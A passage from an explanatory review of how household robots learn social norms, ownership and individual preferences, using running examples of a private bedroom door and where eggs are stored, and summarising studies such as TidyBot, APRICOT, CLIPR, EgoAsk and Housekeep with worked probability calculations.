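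Uncertainty weakens the penalty further. By Oldenburg and Tan's formula, a robot that is 60% sure of the norm expects a penalty of 6 minutes, so it will go in for two items. Their agents don't compute the full formula, because there are too many possible sets of norms. Some agents instead obey every norm whose probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a robot that is 60% sure would act as if there were no norm about the door.

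A hard constraint needs an exception for emergencies. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a logic for writing rules that other rules can defeat. For Ben's door, the rules could be:

- r₁: if the door is closed, it is obligatory not to enter.
- r₂: if someone inside calls for help, it is permitted to enter.
- r₂ > r₁: where the two conflict, the second wins.

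The logic also has an operator for second-best duties, which apply when the robot has failed to fulfill its first duty. A designer could use it to add a rule that if the robot has gone in without permission, it must tell Ben.

Rules with exceptions suit Ben's door better than a weight does, because no amount of tidying makes up for an intrusion. But somebody has to think of the exceptions. A robot with only the rules above would stay outside even if water were running out from under the door. A planner with weights could handle the leak without a special rule, provided it had a penalty for flooding. Weights therefore work better for norms that people often break for ordinary reasons, such as not making noise in the evening.

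Asking is often the best plan. If asking Ben through the door takes 2 minutes and he says yes, the robot is better off even with one item, and it breaks no norm. Similarly, the warning in the broken-glass scenario was one extra action that let the robot avoid choosing between protecting the person and protecting itself.

### What the robot has to find out

To handle the door properly, the robot needs several kinds of information, and different people can supply them:

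| What to learn | For Ben's door | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Don't enter a private room uninvited | The manufacturer, or anyone in the household |
| The context | Whether a closed door means "private" in this home | Ben, or the people who live with him |
| The exceptions | Calls for help, smoke, a leak | The household and the manufacturer |
| The weight, if there is one | How an uninvited entry compares with a delay | Ben, through his choices between plans |
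| The facts that trigger it | This room is Ben's, the door is closed, he hasn't said yes | The robot's sensors, and Ben |

The weight is the hardest of these to obtain. Ben can easily say that he minds people walking in, but he has probably never thought about how many minutes of the robot's time he would give up to prevent it. Kasenberg and Scheutz simply chose their weights.

A mistake about the facts that trigger a norm can look like a mistake about the norm itself. A robot that has the correct rule but misidentifies the room behind a door as a storage closet will still walk in on Ben. Changing the rule would not prevent this, and might make the robot needlessly cautious around closets.

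### Telling the robot, and answering its questions

The easiest way to give a robot a norm is to state it. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models as planners for a simulated household robot. One setting was a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, whose customs the robot received in advance. To find out whether the models followed these customs or relied on what they already knew, the researchers reversed some of them, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. Seven models each attempted 11 such episodes. Under the original customs, 57 of the 77 attempts passed, and 56 of those 57 also passed under the reversed customs.

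So a good model can follow a local norm that contradicts the usual one, as long as someone has told it about the norm. The test covers only one family's customs, and some of the models had already failed with the original versions. But it suggests that a household with unusual rules is not at much of a disadvantage if it writes them down.

A planner that uses formal logic needs written norms translated into that logic first. *SENTINEL* (2025) uses a language model to translate written safety requirements for a household robot into temporal logic, with one formula per requirement. A program can then check the formulas. The translation can only use the vocabulary the designer provides. The prompt in *SENTINEL* allows ten object states, such as open, dirty and plugged in, and none of them records who owns something or whether anyone has given permission. The norm about Ben's door would probably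 need new terms before the model could translate it.

People won't think to state every norm. A planner may apply some common ones unprompted, which Zhao and colleagues test, but the robot will often have to ask about local ones. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus, two each of five kinds, including bathrooms, libraries and kitchens. At each one, Pepper guessed what kind of place it was in, and an experimenter confirmed or corrected the guess. Pepper then asked up to three yes/no questions about whether it was allowed to, for example, talk loudly, listen, watch through its camera or walk around. The three questions took about ten seconds.

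Pepper stored each answer as a norm with an uncertainty interval. An interval of [0,0] means the action is certainly not permitted, and [1,1] means it certainly is. By the end, Pepper had learned that it must not talk loudly anywhere and must not use its camera in bathrooms, but could use it in kitchens. The experimenter did not permit quiet talking in one library but permitted it in another, so the interval for quiet talking in libraries widened from [0,0] to [0,0.5].

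The two libraries may have had different rules. Pepper attached each norm to a type of room, so it could not represent such a difference and recorded it as uncertainty. The same thing would happen with bedrooms. If Ana says that the robot may go into her bedroom, a robot that learns about "bedrooms" will treat her answer as evidence that it may go into Ben's. The robot needs to store whose room the answer was about and who gave it.

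Pepper also chose its questions at random, so it never asked about some actions, such as walking in the kitchen. Because it asked only about permission, it learned that it was allowed to be quiet in a bathroom but not whether it had to be. A household robot should prioritize questions whose answers could change its plan. Even useful questions take people's time. *EgoAsk* (2026) cites a comparison in which learners that asked questions learned concepts better, but their teachers did not spend significantly less time teaching. A family that tolerates three questions on the first day may well switch the robot off after thirty.

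### Norms that depend on ownership

Many household norms apply to an object only because of who owns it. A robot clearing the table therefore has to learn the norm and the ownership together, often from the same remark. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a robot that picks up a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker is telling the robot that the mug belongs to Casey and that it should not pick up the mug for that reason.

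Their system stores these separately. It has general norms, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which protects anything with an owner from being thrown away. It has permissions for single objects, which can serve as exceptions, so Blake can let the robot handle all his possessions except his favorite pencil. It also stores the probability that each object belongs to each person. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than one, because people may own it jointly. If there is a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to Alexis, there is a 75% probability that throwing it away is forbidden, and the robot leaves it alone if that figure is above a threshold set by the user. The system allows anything that no norm forbids.

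The robot learns norms from corrections by looking for a short rule that covers the forbidden cases without covering too many allowed ones. If people stop it from picking up several owned blocks but let it pick up an unowned one, it infers the rule that it must not pick up owned blocks. People can also state a rule directly, and the robot narrows that rule if it conflicts with earlier permissions.

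It can also reason in the other direction, from a norm to an owner, with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability to a mug having an owner, and its only rule is not to throw away owned things. If someone stops it from throwing the mug away, the formula gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the robot concludes that the mug has an owner. But if the mug is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, someone would stop it whether or not the mug had an owner. The formula then gives 1 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, so the probability stays at 30%.

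A reprimand can also mean that the robot has the wrong rules. Tan and colleagues use a rough test for this. If more than 10% of the permissions the robot has received conflict with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

They tested the system on 20 simulated blocks, 15 of which belonged to one of three people. When the robot knew the owners for certain and received permissions for all the blocks, the rules it learned were right 99.5% of the time. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, the figure was 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed it was allowed to do anything. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and people corrected it as it worked. It made about 6 mistakes, while a robot that learned nothing would have made 15.

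A real Baxter robot also learned from the reprimand "No Baxter, that's mine!" It went on clearing the table but left the other red objects alone because it had correctly guessed that they belonged to the same person. When a second user told it to throw one of them away, it refused. Then the second user said that the object was his alone, and the robot threw it away. In Ana's kitchen, a guest could get rid of Ben's mug in the same way. Accepting what people say about ownership makes a robot quick to teach, but when a claim contradicts an earlier one, the robot should at least ask the other person.

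An object's position and who last handled it can help a robot guess the owner, but people often use things that aren't theirs. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi et al., 2026) presents COIN, a system designed to distinguish borrowing from owning. A language model receives a short description of each member of the household, a history of who has used the object, and information about similar and nearby objects. It then gives each person an ownership score between 0 and 1. For example, if a child uses a laptop once and his father, who works in an office, uses it every day, the child is unlikely to be its owner.

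The robot asks about an object only when the scores leave its ownership uncertain. COIN judges this using conformal prediction, which uses objects with known owners to set how high a person's score must be for that person to count as a plausible owner. The aim is for the plausible owners to include a true owner at least 80% of the time. In a simulated home with three people and 34 objects, COIN identified the exact set of owners 98.8% of the time after asking its questions. In one error, it assigned the son's cup to his mother because its ownership estimates for other objects had reinforced the wrong answer. The experiment used computer-generated records of who had used what, but a real robot would have to recognize people and objects before it could compile such a history.

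*COOL* (2026) describes a robot that learns who owns what in an office only by watching people handle things over a long period. It looks for new evidence when its memory is out of date, and it adapts when objects change owners. This saves people from answering questions, but a robot that learns only from use may conclude that Ben's mug now belongs to Ana if she borrows it every morning, even though Ben still thinks of it as his.

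### Learning norms by watching

People who obey a prohibition may give a visible sign of it, such as a detour. Suppose that Ana needs scissors and the nearest pair is in Ben's room, but she walks to the garage for another pair. She might do this nine times in ten if there were a norm against getting scissors from Ben's room, and one time in ten if there weren't. A robot that had thought the norm 20% likely should now think it 69% likely. However, if Ana didn't know about the scissors in Ben's room, her walk would be no evidence of a norm.

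Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn norms by observing one another. Each agent predicts what the others would probably do to get apples if a particular norm were in force, and compares this with what they actually do. It assumes that the others know and share the same norms and mostly comply with them. It updates its confidence in each possible norm separately because there are too many combinations of norms to consider.

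In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and had to identify those five among 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions. The exception was a norm that farmers must pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers often failed to obey it because they had to chase a moving cleaner, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the norm didn't exist. Its confidence in the norm reached only 40% on average.

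By the end, the newcomer had learned 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it learned were real. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. Nobody had ever moved in those conditions because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. Other false norms differed from real ones only in a number. In a home, a robot like this might never see anyone use the dining room on weekdays and infer that doing so is forbidden.

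Language models make a similar mistake with people's habits. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a newcomer model to a group of models discussing exam questions. The others share their answers only with those who follow a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and reply "No response" to anyone who breaks it. A newcomer with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Adding a separate component to infer the rule helped a lot, though results varied with the kind of rule and the model used for the component.

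The researchers then gave individual members their own habits, which nobody enforced. Newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and the better a model was at following the rule, the more of the habits it copied. One newcomer inferred that every message had to contain the required symbol, a second symbol and two odd words, although only the first mattered to the group. Wynn and colleagues then made copying burdensome by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy pointless actions less when doing so is a burden, but the models kept copying, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell sharply. A household robot with this weakness would treat Ana's place for eggs as a house rule.

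Clearer signs of disapproval seem to help. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer moves around simulated places such as a café or a clothing store, where six to ten agents are subject to a hidden norm. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't know them from training. A red X appears over any agent that breaks the norm, including the newcomer. When the researchers gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm. They tried this only with eight norms that the model had already mastered, but the difference from Wynn and colleagues' results makes sense, because a red X appears at the moment of the offense, while "No response" could be a reaction to anything in the message.

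Even with such clear feedback, most norms were hard for the models to learn. After 200 steps of interaction, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7% of episodes, so most of the difficulty was in discovering the norm rather than following it. Norms about where agents may go, the kind most like the one on Ben's door, were among the easier ones, and each model succeeded 69.4% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on these norms fell to 44.4% when the researchers moved it to a new layout, so some of what it had learned depended on the original layout.

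The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then observed other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, none of which was penalized. Since the simulation punishes every violation, the first of those moves was enough to rule the inference out, but the model dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants more often reported learning by watching others. A robot that has to be reprimanded before it learns would have to walk in on Ben to learn that he values his privacy.

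Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn much more from watching others, because they calculate how surprising each action would be under each candidate norm. However, the candidates must include the right norm, and nobody has such a list for a real home. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to propose likely norms, which Bayesian inference could then test against what people do. Training alone has not yet solved the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate with new norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others.

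## Representing and learning one person's preferences

A robot can learn a preference from one person, because nobody else has to share it or expect it. Ana decides where her eggs go, and she can tell the robot in a sentence. But she won't do this for everything she owns, so the robot has to generalize from the few things she has said or done to objects it has never seen her handle. It also has to store what it learns in a form the planner can use.

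### Weights, written rules and prohibitions

In Gerevini and Long's planning language, Ana's preference would be a soft constraint. A plan that doesn't end with the eggs in the pantry would receive a penalty of, say, 5. A designer could use the same formula as a hard constraint, since only the label "preference" and the weight make it soft.

As with the penalty on Ben's door, the total depends on what counts as one violation. A dozen eggs in the fridge could add a penalty of 5 if one label covers the whole box, or 60 if each egg has its own.

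Weights are also hard to choose. To put a constraint ahead of saving time, its weight must be larger than any amount of time a plan could take, which the designer may not know. Gerevini and Long suggest a way around this:

cost = V + (1 − 1/t)

V is 1 if the plan breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the plan's duration. The part in brackets is always below 1, so duration only decides between plans with the same V. Suppose a 10-minute plan puts the eggs in the fridge and a 1,000-minute plan puts them in the pantry. The first plan's cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the second's is 0.999, so the robot would spend more than 16 hours getting the eggs into the pantry, even though Ana's preference probably isn't that strong.

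A written rule such as "put eggs in the pantry" requires no arithmetic. Ana can read and correct it, and one language model can use a rule that another wrote. But the rule doesn't show how much the pantry matters to her. If the pantry is full, the model has to guess whether she would prefer the eggs in the fridge or on the counter.

*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) turns a person's ratings of a voice assistant's possible actions, such as sharing a recording with the manufacturer, into permissions and prohibitions. Ratings run from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval), and the system estimates missing ratings from those of similar users. In one example, a rating of −0.25 or below becomes a prohibition, 0.25 or above becomes a permission, and anything in between produces no rule. In a study with 47 people, participants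 found the rules predicted for them more appropriate than randomly generated ones.

This conversion discards the strength of the preference. If Ana rates "eggs in the fridge" 2 out of 5, the rating becomes −0.5 on the new scale, and the robot is not allowed to use the fridge at all. A rating of 1 would have the same effect.

Serramia and colleagues call these permissions and prohibitions "norms", but each set represents the preferences of a single user. Nobody else has to expect the same thing. The format would work equally well for a real norm, or for the average opinion of everyone in their survey. A planner for Ana and Ben's home could contain all of the following:

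| Stored rule | Source | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: eggs in the fridge | Ana's rating | Ana |
| Forbidden: shoes indoors | What this household expects | The household |
| Forbidden: entering Ben's room uninvited | A norm of privacy | Ben |

If the robot stored only the first column, it would have no reason to treat the three rules differently. It might refuse when Ana asks it to put eggs in the fridge, or enter Ben's room when she tells it to. The same problem arises with weights and written rules, so the planner needs a separate record of where each rule came from, however the preferences are stored.

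### From a few placements to a rule

Until a few years ago, a tidying robot usually needed either a location for every object or a large collection of other people's choices. In 2023, Wu, Antonova and colleagues, in *TidyBot*, showed that a language model could generalize from a handful of one person's placements. Their method has these steps:

1. The user gives a few examples, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a black shirt and a dark purple one in the closet.
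2. The language model summarizes them in a general rule: the drawer is for light clothes and the closet is for dark ones.
3. The model receives the summary and a list of new objects, and chooses a place for each. Black socks go in the closet and a white shirt goes in the drawer.
4. On a real robot, the categories in the summary also tell the camera software what to look for. It only has to distinguish light clothes from dark ones, and doesn't need to recognize every garment.

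To test the first three steps, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each has between two and five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place. They measured placement accuracy, the share of objects put where the target user would have put them. The results for new objects were:

| What the model had to go on | Placement accuracy |
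|---|---|
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The model's own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The first figure doesn't estimate how often common sense fails in real homes, because Wu and colleagues built the scenarios to vary. Some users sort by type of object, some by material and others by use, such as winter and summer clothes. The users are also invented, and have more regular habits than most people. A short summary written by a person was enough to place 97.5% of the new objects, so the scenarios can't contain many habits that are hard to summarize briefly.

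When a person wrote the summary instead of the model, the error rate fell from 8.8% to 2.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from writing the summary rather than applying it. The model was a version of GPT-3, and older versions did worse on new objects, partly because their summaries tended to list the examples individually. For example, "yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer" is true but doesn't help with a beige shirt. The broader summary "clothes go in the drawer" would cover the beige shirt but would also send black shirts to the wrong place.

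A wheeled robot with an arm then ran the whole method on eight rooms' worth of scattered objects and put away 85% of them correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the overhead camera found, so the failures came from perceiving and handling objects.

### What one box of eggs can teach

In Wu and colleagues' scenarios, every place comes with two examples. At home, the robot may have to start from a single event. Suppose it sees Ana put a box of farm eggs in the pantry on a day when the fridge is full. At least four rules explain what she did, and they lead to different plans on a day when the fridge has room:

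| Possible rule | Farm eggs | Supermarket eggs | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs go in the pantry | Pantry | Pantry | Not covered |
| Food that keeps without chilling goes in the pantry | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Farm eggs go in the pantry, other eggs in the fridge | Pantry | Fridge | Not covered |
| Eggs go in the fridge unless it is full | Fridge | Fridge | Not covered |

More observations won't necessarily help. If Ana always buys farm eggs and the fridge is always full on shopping day, a hundred trips support all four rules equally. In the calculation at the start, two sightings made the robot 90% sure that Ana was a "pantry person", but it was considering only two possibilities. To choose among these four rules, the robot needs to see what Ana does when she buys other eggs or when the fridge has room.

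The robot therefore has to learn how general the rule is, what conditions it depends on and what exceptions it has. Later, it has to notice if the rule has changed. There may also be no rule to learn. A participant in the *EgoAsk* study described leaving small objects somewhere "without thinking, just putting it down". If Ana leaves a pair of scissors on the windowsill that way, a robot that treats every placement as a preference will keep returning them there.

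### Asking which rule is right

Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, address this ambiguity with a robot that puts groceries in a fridge and asks yes/no questions. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads two demonstrations and proposes five preferences that fit both of them.
2. The robot makes a plan for each candidate preference, then scores every plan against every candidate.
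3. If one plan does well enough across the candidates, the robot carries it out without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, the language model writes a set of possible questions, and the robot asks the one that should reduce its uncertainty the most. It updates the probability of each candidate and returns to step 3.

For step 3, the robot calculates how much each plan could lose by being wrong. It stops asking once some plan ξ satisfies

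Σ P(θᵢ) · [best score under θᵢ − score of ξ under θᵢ] ≤ ε

where θᵢ is a candidate preference, P(θᵢ) is its probability, and ε is a small number chosen in advance. If Ana brings home farm eggs and the fridge is full again, all four of her possible rules put the eggs in the pantry. The robot still doesn't know which rule is right, but it has no need to ask today.

For step 4, the robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ P(θᵢ) log₂ P(θᵢ), which is 2 bits for four equally likely rules. Suppose the robot asks whether supermarket eggs would go in the pantry when the fridge has room. Two of the rules imply "yes" and two imply "no", so either answer leaves two rules and removes 1 bit. If the robot asks about farm eggs instead, only the last rule implies "no". There is a 3/4 chance of a "yes", which leaves three rules and 1.58 bits, and a 1/4 chance of a "no", which leaves one rule and 0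 bits. That question removes only 0.81 bits on average, so the robot should ask about the supermarket eggs.

In 100 test cases, with a language model playing the user, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. TidyBot's approach of summarizing the examples without asking questions scored 35%. A language model that ran the whole conversation by itself scored 39%, although it asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. This test is stricter than the one on which TidyBot scored 91.2%, because an answer counts only if the whole resulting plan satisfies the user's preference.

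Wang and colleagues also had the robot change its plan when objects didn't fit. In one scenario, the robot first planned to put a pepper and a pineapple on the bottom shelf. A collision check showed that they didn't both fit, so the robot moved the pepper to a place on the top shelf that the user would also accept. In the hardest real-robot scenario, 89% of objects ended up in a place that satisfied the learned preference.

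The method assumes that one of the candidate rules is equivalent to the true preference. If Ana left the eggs in the pantry because she was about to bake a cake, none of the four rules is right, and the robot will choose whichever wrong rule best fits her answers.

### Starting from the decisions

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that starts from the choices the robot will face rather than from the user's past behavior. A language model reads about ten sample requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which one the user prefers. It looks for features that distinguish the responses, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the user about each feature not yet settled in the conversation. It then writes a numbered list of rules.

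Turning a user's request into a rule can distort its conditions. In one example, a user asks for no caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule is to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. If the user finishes lunch at 1 pm, the rule excludes coffee an hour too early.

CLIPR can correct some mistakes while the robot is working. The user accepts or rejects each decision, and CLIPR tracks its own accuracy. If accuracy falls unusually far below its average, CLIPR can ask a clarifying question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

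Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with TidyBot's method on three sets of tasks, again with simulated users. Averaged over four recent language models, the accuracy was:

| Task | No information about the user | TidyBot's method | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Choosing where an object goes | 28.0% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Fetching a drink, snack or other item | 30.8% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

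In the fetching task, the user has a fixed ranking, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Summarized examples hardly helped, probably because eleven examples reveal little of a ranking that a person can state in one answer. In the placement task, the "user" prefers the place that the most annotators accepted. CLIPR's 47.8% therefore measures how well it can recover a typical preference, not how well it would learn the preferences of a particular person like Ana.

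Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR. It asked each person up to five questions before making a series of kitchen decisions. CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time in situations like the sample requests and 87.3% of the time in less familiar ones. A system that kept the conversation but didn't turn it into rules scored 69.5% and 85.3%, so writing rules clearly helped only in the familiar situations. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. However, the study used a fixed preference profile for all the systems it compared, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about how well CLIPR would uncover someone's habits at home.

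### Asking at the right moment

People may find a question about an object easier to answer while they are holding it. In *EgoAsk*, the user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. When the robot notices an object, it looks up household tasks that involve the object and works out what personal information could change how it would do those tasks. For a cup, that might be who owns it, what they drink from it and whether other people may use it.

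The robot discards anything it already knows, then scores each remaining gap in its knowledge from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness in later tasks. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the gap with the highest product. If every product is zero, it waits. When someone is drinking from a cup, it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" If the user replies that they only use it for water, the robot stores that the cup is used only for water.

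Eighteen people tested the glasses in a simulated home, tidying three sets of five objects. With one set, they had to decide for themselves what to tell the robot. With another, it asked questions afterwards, and with another, it asked while they worked. They rated different kinds of effort from 1 to 7:

| Type of effort | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
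|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Coping with interruptions | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Because the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what information it lacked, and when it asked immediately, they didn't have to rely on memory. There is weaker evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive, and overall workload hardly differed. Eleven of the 18 participants liked questions during the task best, but some preferred to finish tidying first. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

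The study didn't measure whether the robot's knowledge was correct or complete, and participants had no easy way to check. When the robot replied, "Okay, I've remembered it," one participant wondered what it had remembered. The researchers recommend that the robot repeat the object, the fact and any qualification such as "usually", and ask whether an unclear answer describes one occasion or a lasting habit. With Ana's eggs, the robot could just ask, "Do they always go in the pantry, or only today?"

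### Whether to help at all

Ana may also care whether the robot does a task at all. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) describes TAACo, which predicts whether a person wants the robot to do a task now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone.

In one interview study, five people aged 65 to 85 each discussed between 74 and 85 household tasks. Their preferences differed widely, with an average agreement of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One participant was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it personally. These differences show that one setting won't suit everybody, though five people are too few to show how much older adults differ in general.

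Many participants attached conditions to their answers. One wanted the robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends, when the participant had time to do it. Another was happy for the robot to put the pots away, but not while the participant was asleep. A third didn't mind the robot folding laundry, but wanted it to wait if they were near the closet, where there was little room to move. Patel and Chernova calculated that participants would have needed an average of 76.5 explicit rules for every 100 scenarios, so writing rules would be hardly quicker than answering for each scenario separately.

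TAACo learns one person's preferences from their answers and the reasons they give. GPT-4 scores each task on concepts such as how fragile the objects are, how dull the work is and whether someone might be particular about it. A small neural network, trained only on that person's data, then learns which concepts matter to them. After feedback on 40 tasks, TAACo predicted the right response 71% of the time, compared with about 46% for a system that applied explicit rules. Without training on the reasons, its accuracy fell to 64%.

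A reason can also settle a question faster than a yes/no answer. If Ana says she used the pantry "because the fridge was full", she rules out three of the four egg rules, while the best yes/no question rules out two.

A user's reasons may help distinguish a preference from a norm. In the interviews, one reason for letting the robot cook was "I don't like cooking", which concerns only the person who said it. The fire risk was a reason to keep the robot away from the stove, and that risk also affects everyone else in the building. TAACo stores both as one user's preferred response.

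Predictions based on concepts can fail when the model and the person interpret those concepts differently. Correcting GPT-4's scores to match the participants' own explanations raised accuracy from 71% to 89%. Other errors came from exceptions that TAACo couldn't have learned from its training data. For example, one participant didn't want the robot to touch their pet, but neither of the tasks involving the pet was among the examples. In 9% of cases, TAACo chose to do something the person wanted it to leave alone. When a wrong guess would upset someone, the robot should ask, even if its confidence in the prediction is high.

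### When a preference changes

CarryOn handled changes to a user's stored diet fairly well. But Ana may not think to tell the robot that she now keeps her eggs in the fridge. Patel and Chernova leave changing preferences to future work, and Hyk and Saisubramanian assume preferences stay the same while the robot is in use.

CLIPR's safeguard against bad rules could make a change in the user's preference harder to learn. Suppose the user has accepted the pantry 30 times since the last revision, and then wants the fridge twice. The old rule fits 30 of the 32 decisions and the new one fits only two, so CLIPR would reject the new rule. The safeguard helps when the user's feedback is misleading, but it weighs old and recent decisions equally.

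A robot that allows for change can react much sooner. Say it assigns a 5% probability to Ana having switched to the fridge, and assumes that she follows her current habit nine times in ten. After it sees eggs in the fridge once, the probability that she has switched rises to 32%, and after a second time, to 81%. At 32%, the robot shouldn't rewrite the rule, but it has a good reason to ask Ana.

The robot should also keep the old rule, with a record of when it applied. The glasses in *EgoAsk* store the source and time of each fact and update the fact when the user corrects it, which is a start. But if Ana moved the eggs because of a heatwave, her preference hasn't changed. The robot has discovered a new condition, and the eggs should go back in the pantry when the weather cools.

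## Combining evidence from many people with evidence from one

Before Ana has shown the robot anything, it can only go by what other people do. Later it has evidence about her as well, and the designer has to decide how much each kind should count. There are three basic options:

- One model for everyone: the robot learns where people generally put things and does the same in every home.
- One model per person: the robot learns Ana's preferences from Ana alone.
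- Partial pooling: the robot estimates Ana's preferences from her data and other people's data together, and relies more on hers as it collects more.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, describe the drawbacks of the first two. A single shared model often neglects people with minority preferences. Separate models are unstable because each person gives little feedback and some of it is mistaken. The paper mainly concerns devices such as exoskeletons, where a company would also have to validate every model before release, but the other problems arise in a kitchen too.

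### One standard for every home

In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) built a test in which a simulated robot tidies a house without being told what is out of place. To decide what counts as tidy, they recruited 372 people online. Each annotator saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's surfaces and containers into three groups: likely places before tidying, likely places after tidying, and implausible places. The researchers collected ten annotations for every pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room. A place is "correct" if more than half of the ten annotators chose it for the tidy house.

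Agreement was limited. Kant and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Even after they kept only the eight out of ten annotations that agreed best, about 90% of the data showed only "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means scores from about 0.2 to 0.6. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicine and packaged food.

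A simulated agent with perfect knowledge of the standard puts every object in a correct place, but on average only 65% of annotators agree with its placements. The other 35% did not mark the agent's choice as correct, even though they could mark several places.

The instructions asked where an object is "likely" to be in a clean house, not where the annotators kept their own. Kant and colleagues did tell them that preferences vary and that the aim was to capture this diversity. Two of the test's secondary scores preserve some of it, but the majority rule removes it from the main one. The result is a typical preference, and the planner they trained on it has no way to represent anything else. It ranks places by

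P(room | object) × P(place | object, room)

and neither term depends on who lives in the house.

*LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2024) aims to adapt a planner to each household, since one may keep a coffee mug on the dining table and another in a kitchen cabinet. The researchers trained a language model on Housekeep in two stages. The model first imitated demonstrations by a program that knew the correct places. It then practiced on further tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the plans that had put an object in a correct place.

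However, both the demonstrations and the rewards came from Housekeep's annotators. The experiment's four scenes have different rooms and furniture, but none has residents with their own preferences. So despite its name, LLM-Personalize fits the majority's preferences. It does this fairly well, correcting a net 20% to 43% of misplaced objects on new tasks, depending on the scene. Without the training, the same planner scored below zero in all four scenes, often because it moved objects that were already in the right place.

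The method could learn Ana's preferences if her judgments replaced the annotators'. But the practice stage had two rounds of 20 tasks with five attempts at each, so she would have to judge the results of 200 attempts.

### How far one placement should move the robot

Suppose a survey finds that people put eggs in the fridge 80% of the time, and the robot then sees Ana put eggs in the pantry once. The chance that her next box goes in the fridge depends on how much households differ, which can't be worked out from the 80% figure.

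Let p be the probability that a particular household puts a box of eggs in the fridge. A common way to describe how p varies between households is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works as if the robot had already seen a placements in the fridge and b in the pantry, and a and b need not be whole numbers. After f more in the fridge and g more in the pantry, the probability that the next box goes in the fridge is

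(a + f) / (a + b + f + g)

Beta(8, 2) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both give a starting estimate of 0.8, but they assume different amounts of variation between households. Under Beta(8, 2), most households are alike, and each uses the fridge about four times in five. A single pantry placement by Ana could easily be the one time in five she doesn't use the fridge, so the estimate only falls to 8/11, or 0.73. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), most households almost always use the fridge or almost always use the pantry. One placement is then strong evidence of which kind Ana's is, and the estimate falls to 0.8/2, or 0.40.

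The same formula can be written as a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − w) × 0.8 + w × (Ana's own fridge share), where w = n / (n + a + b)

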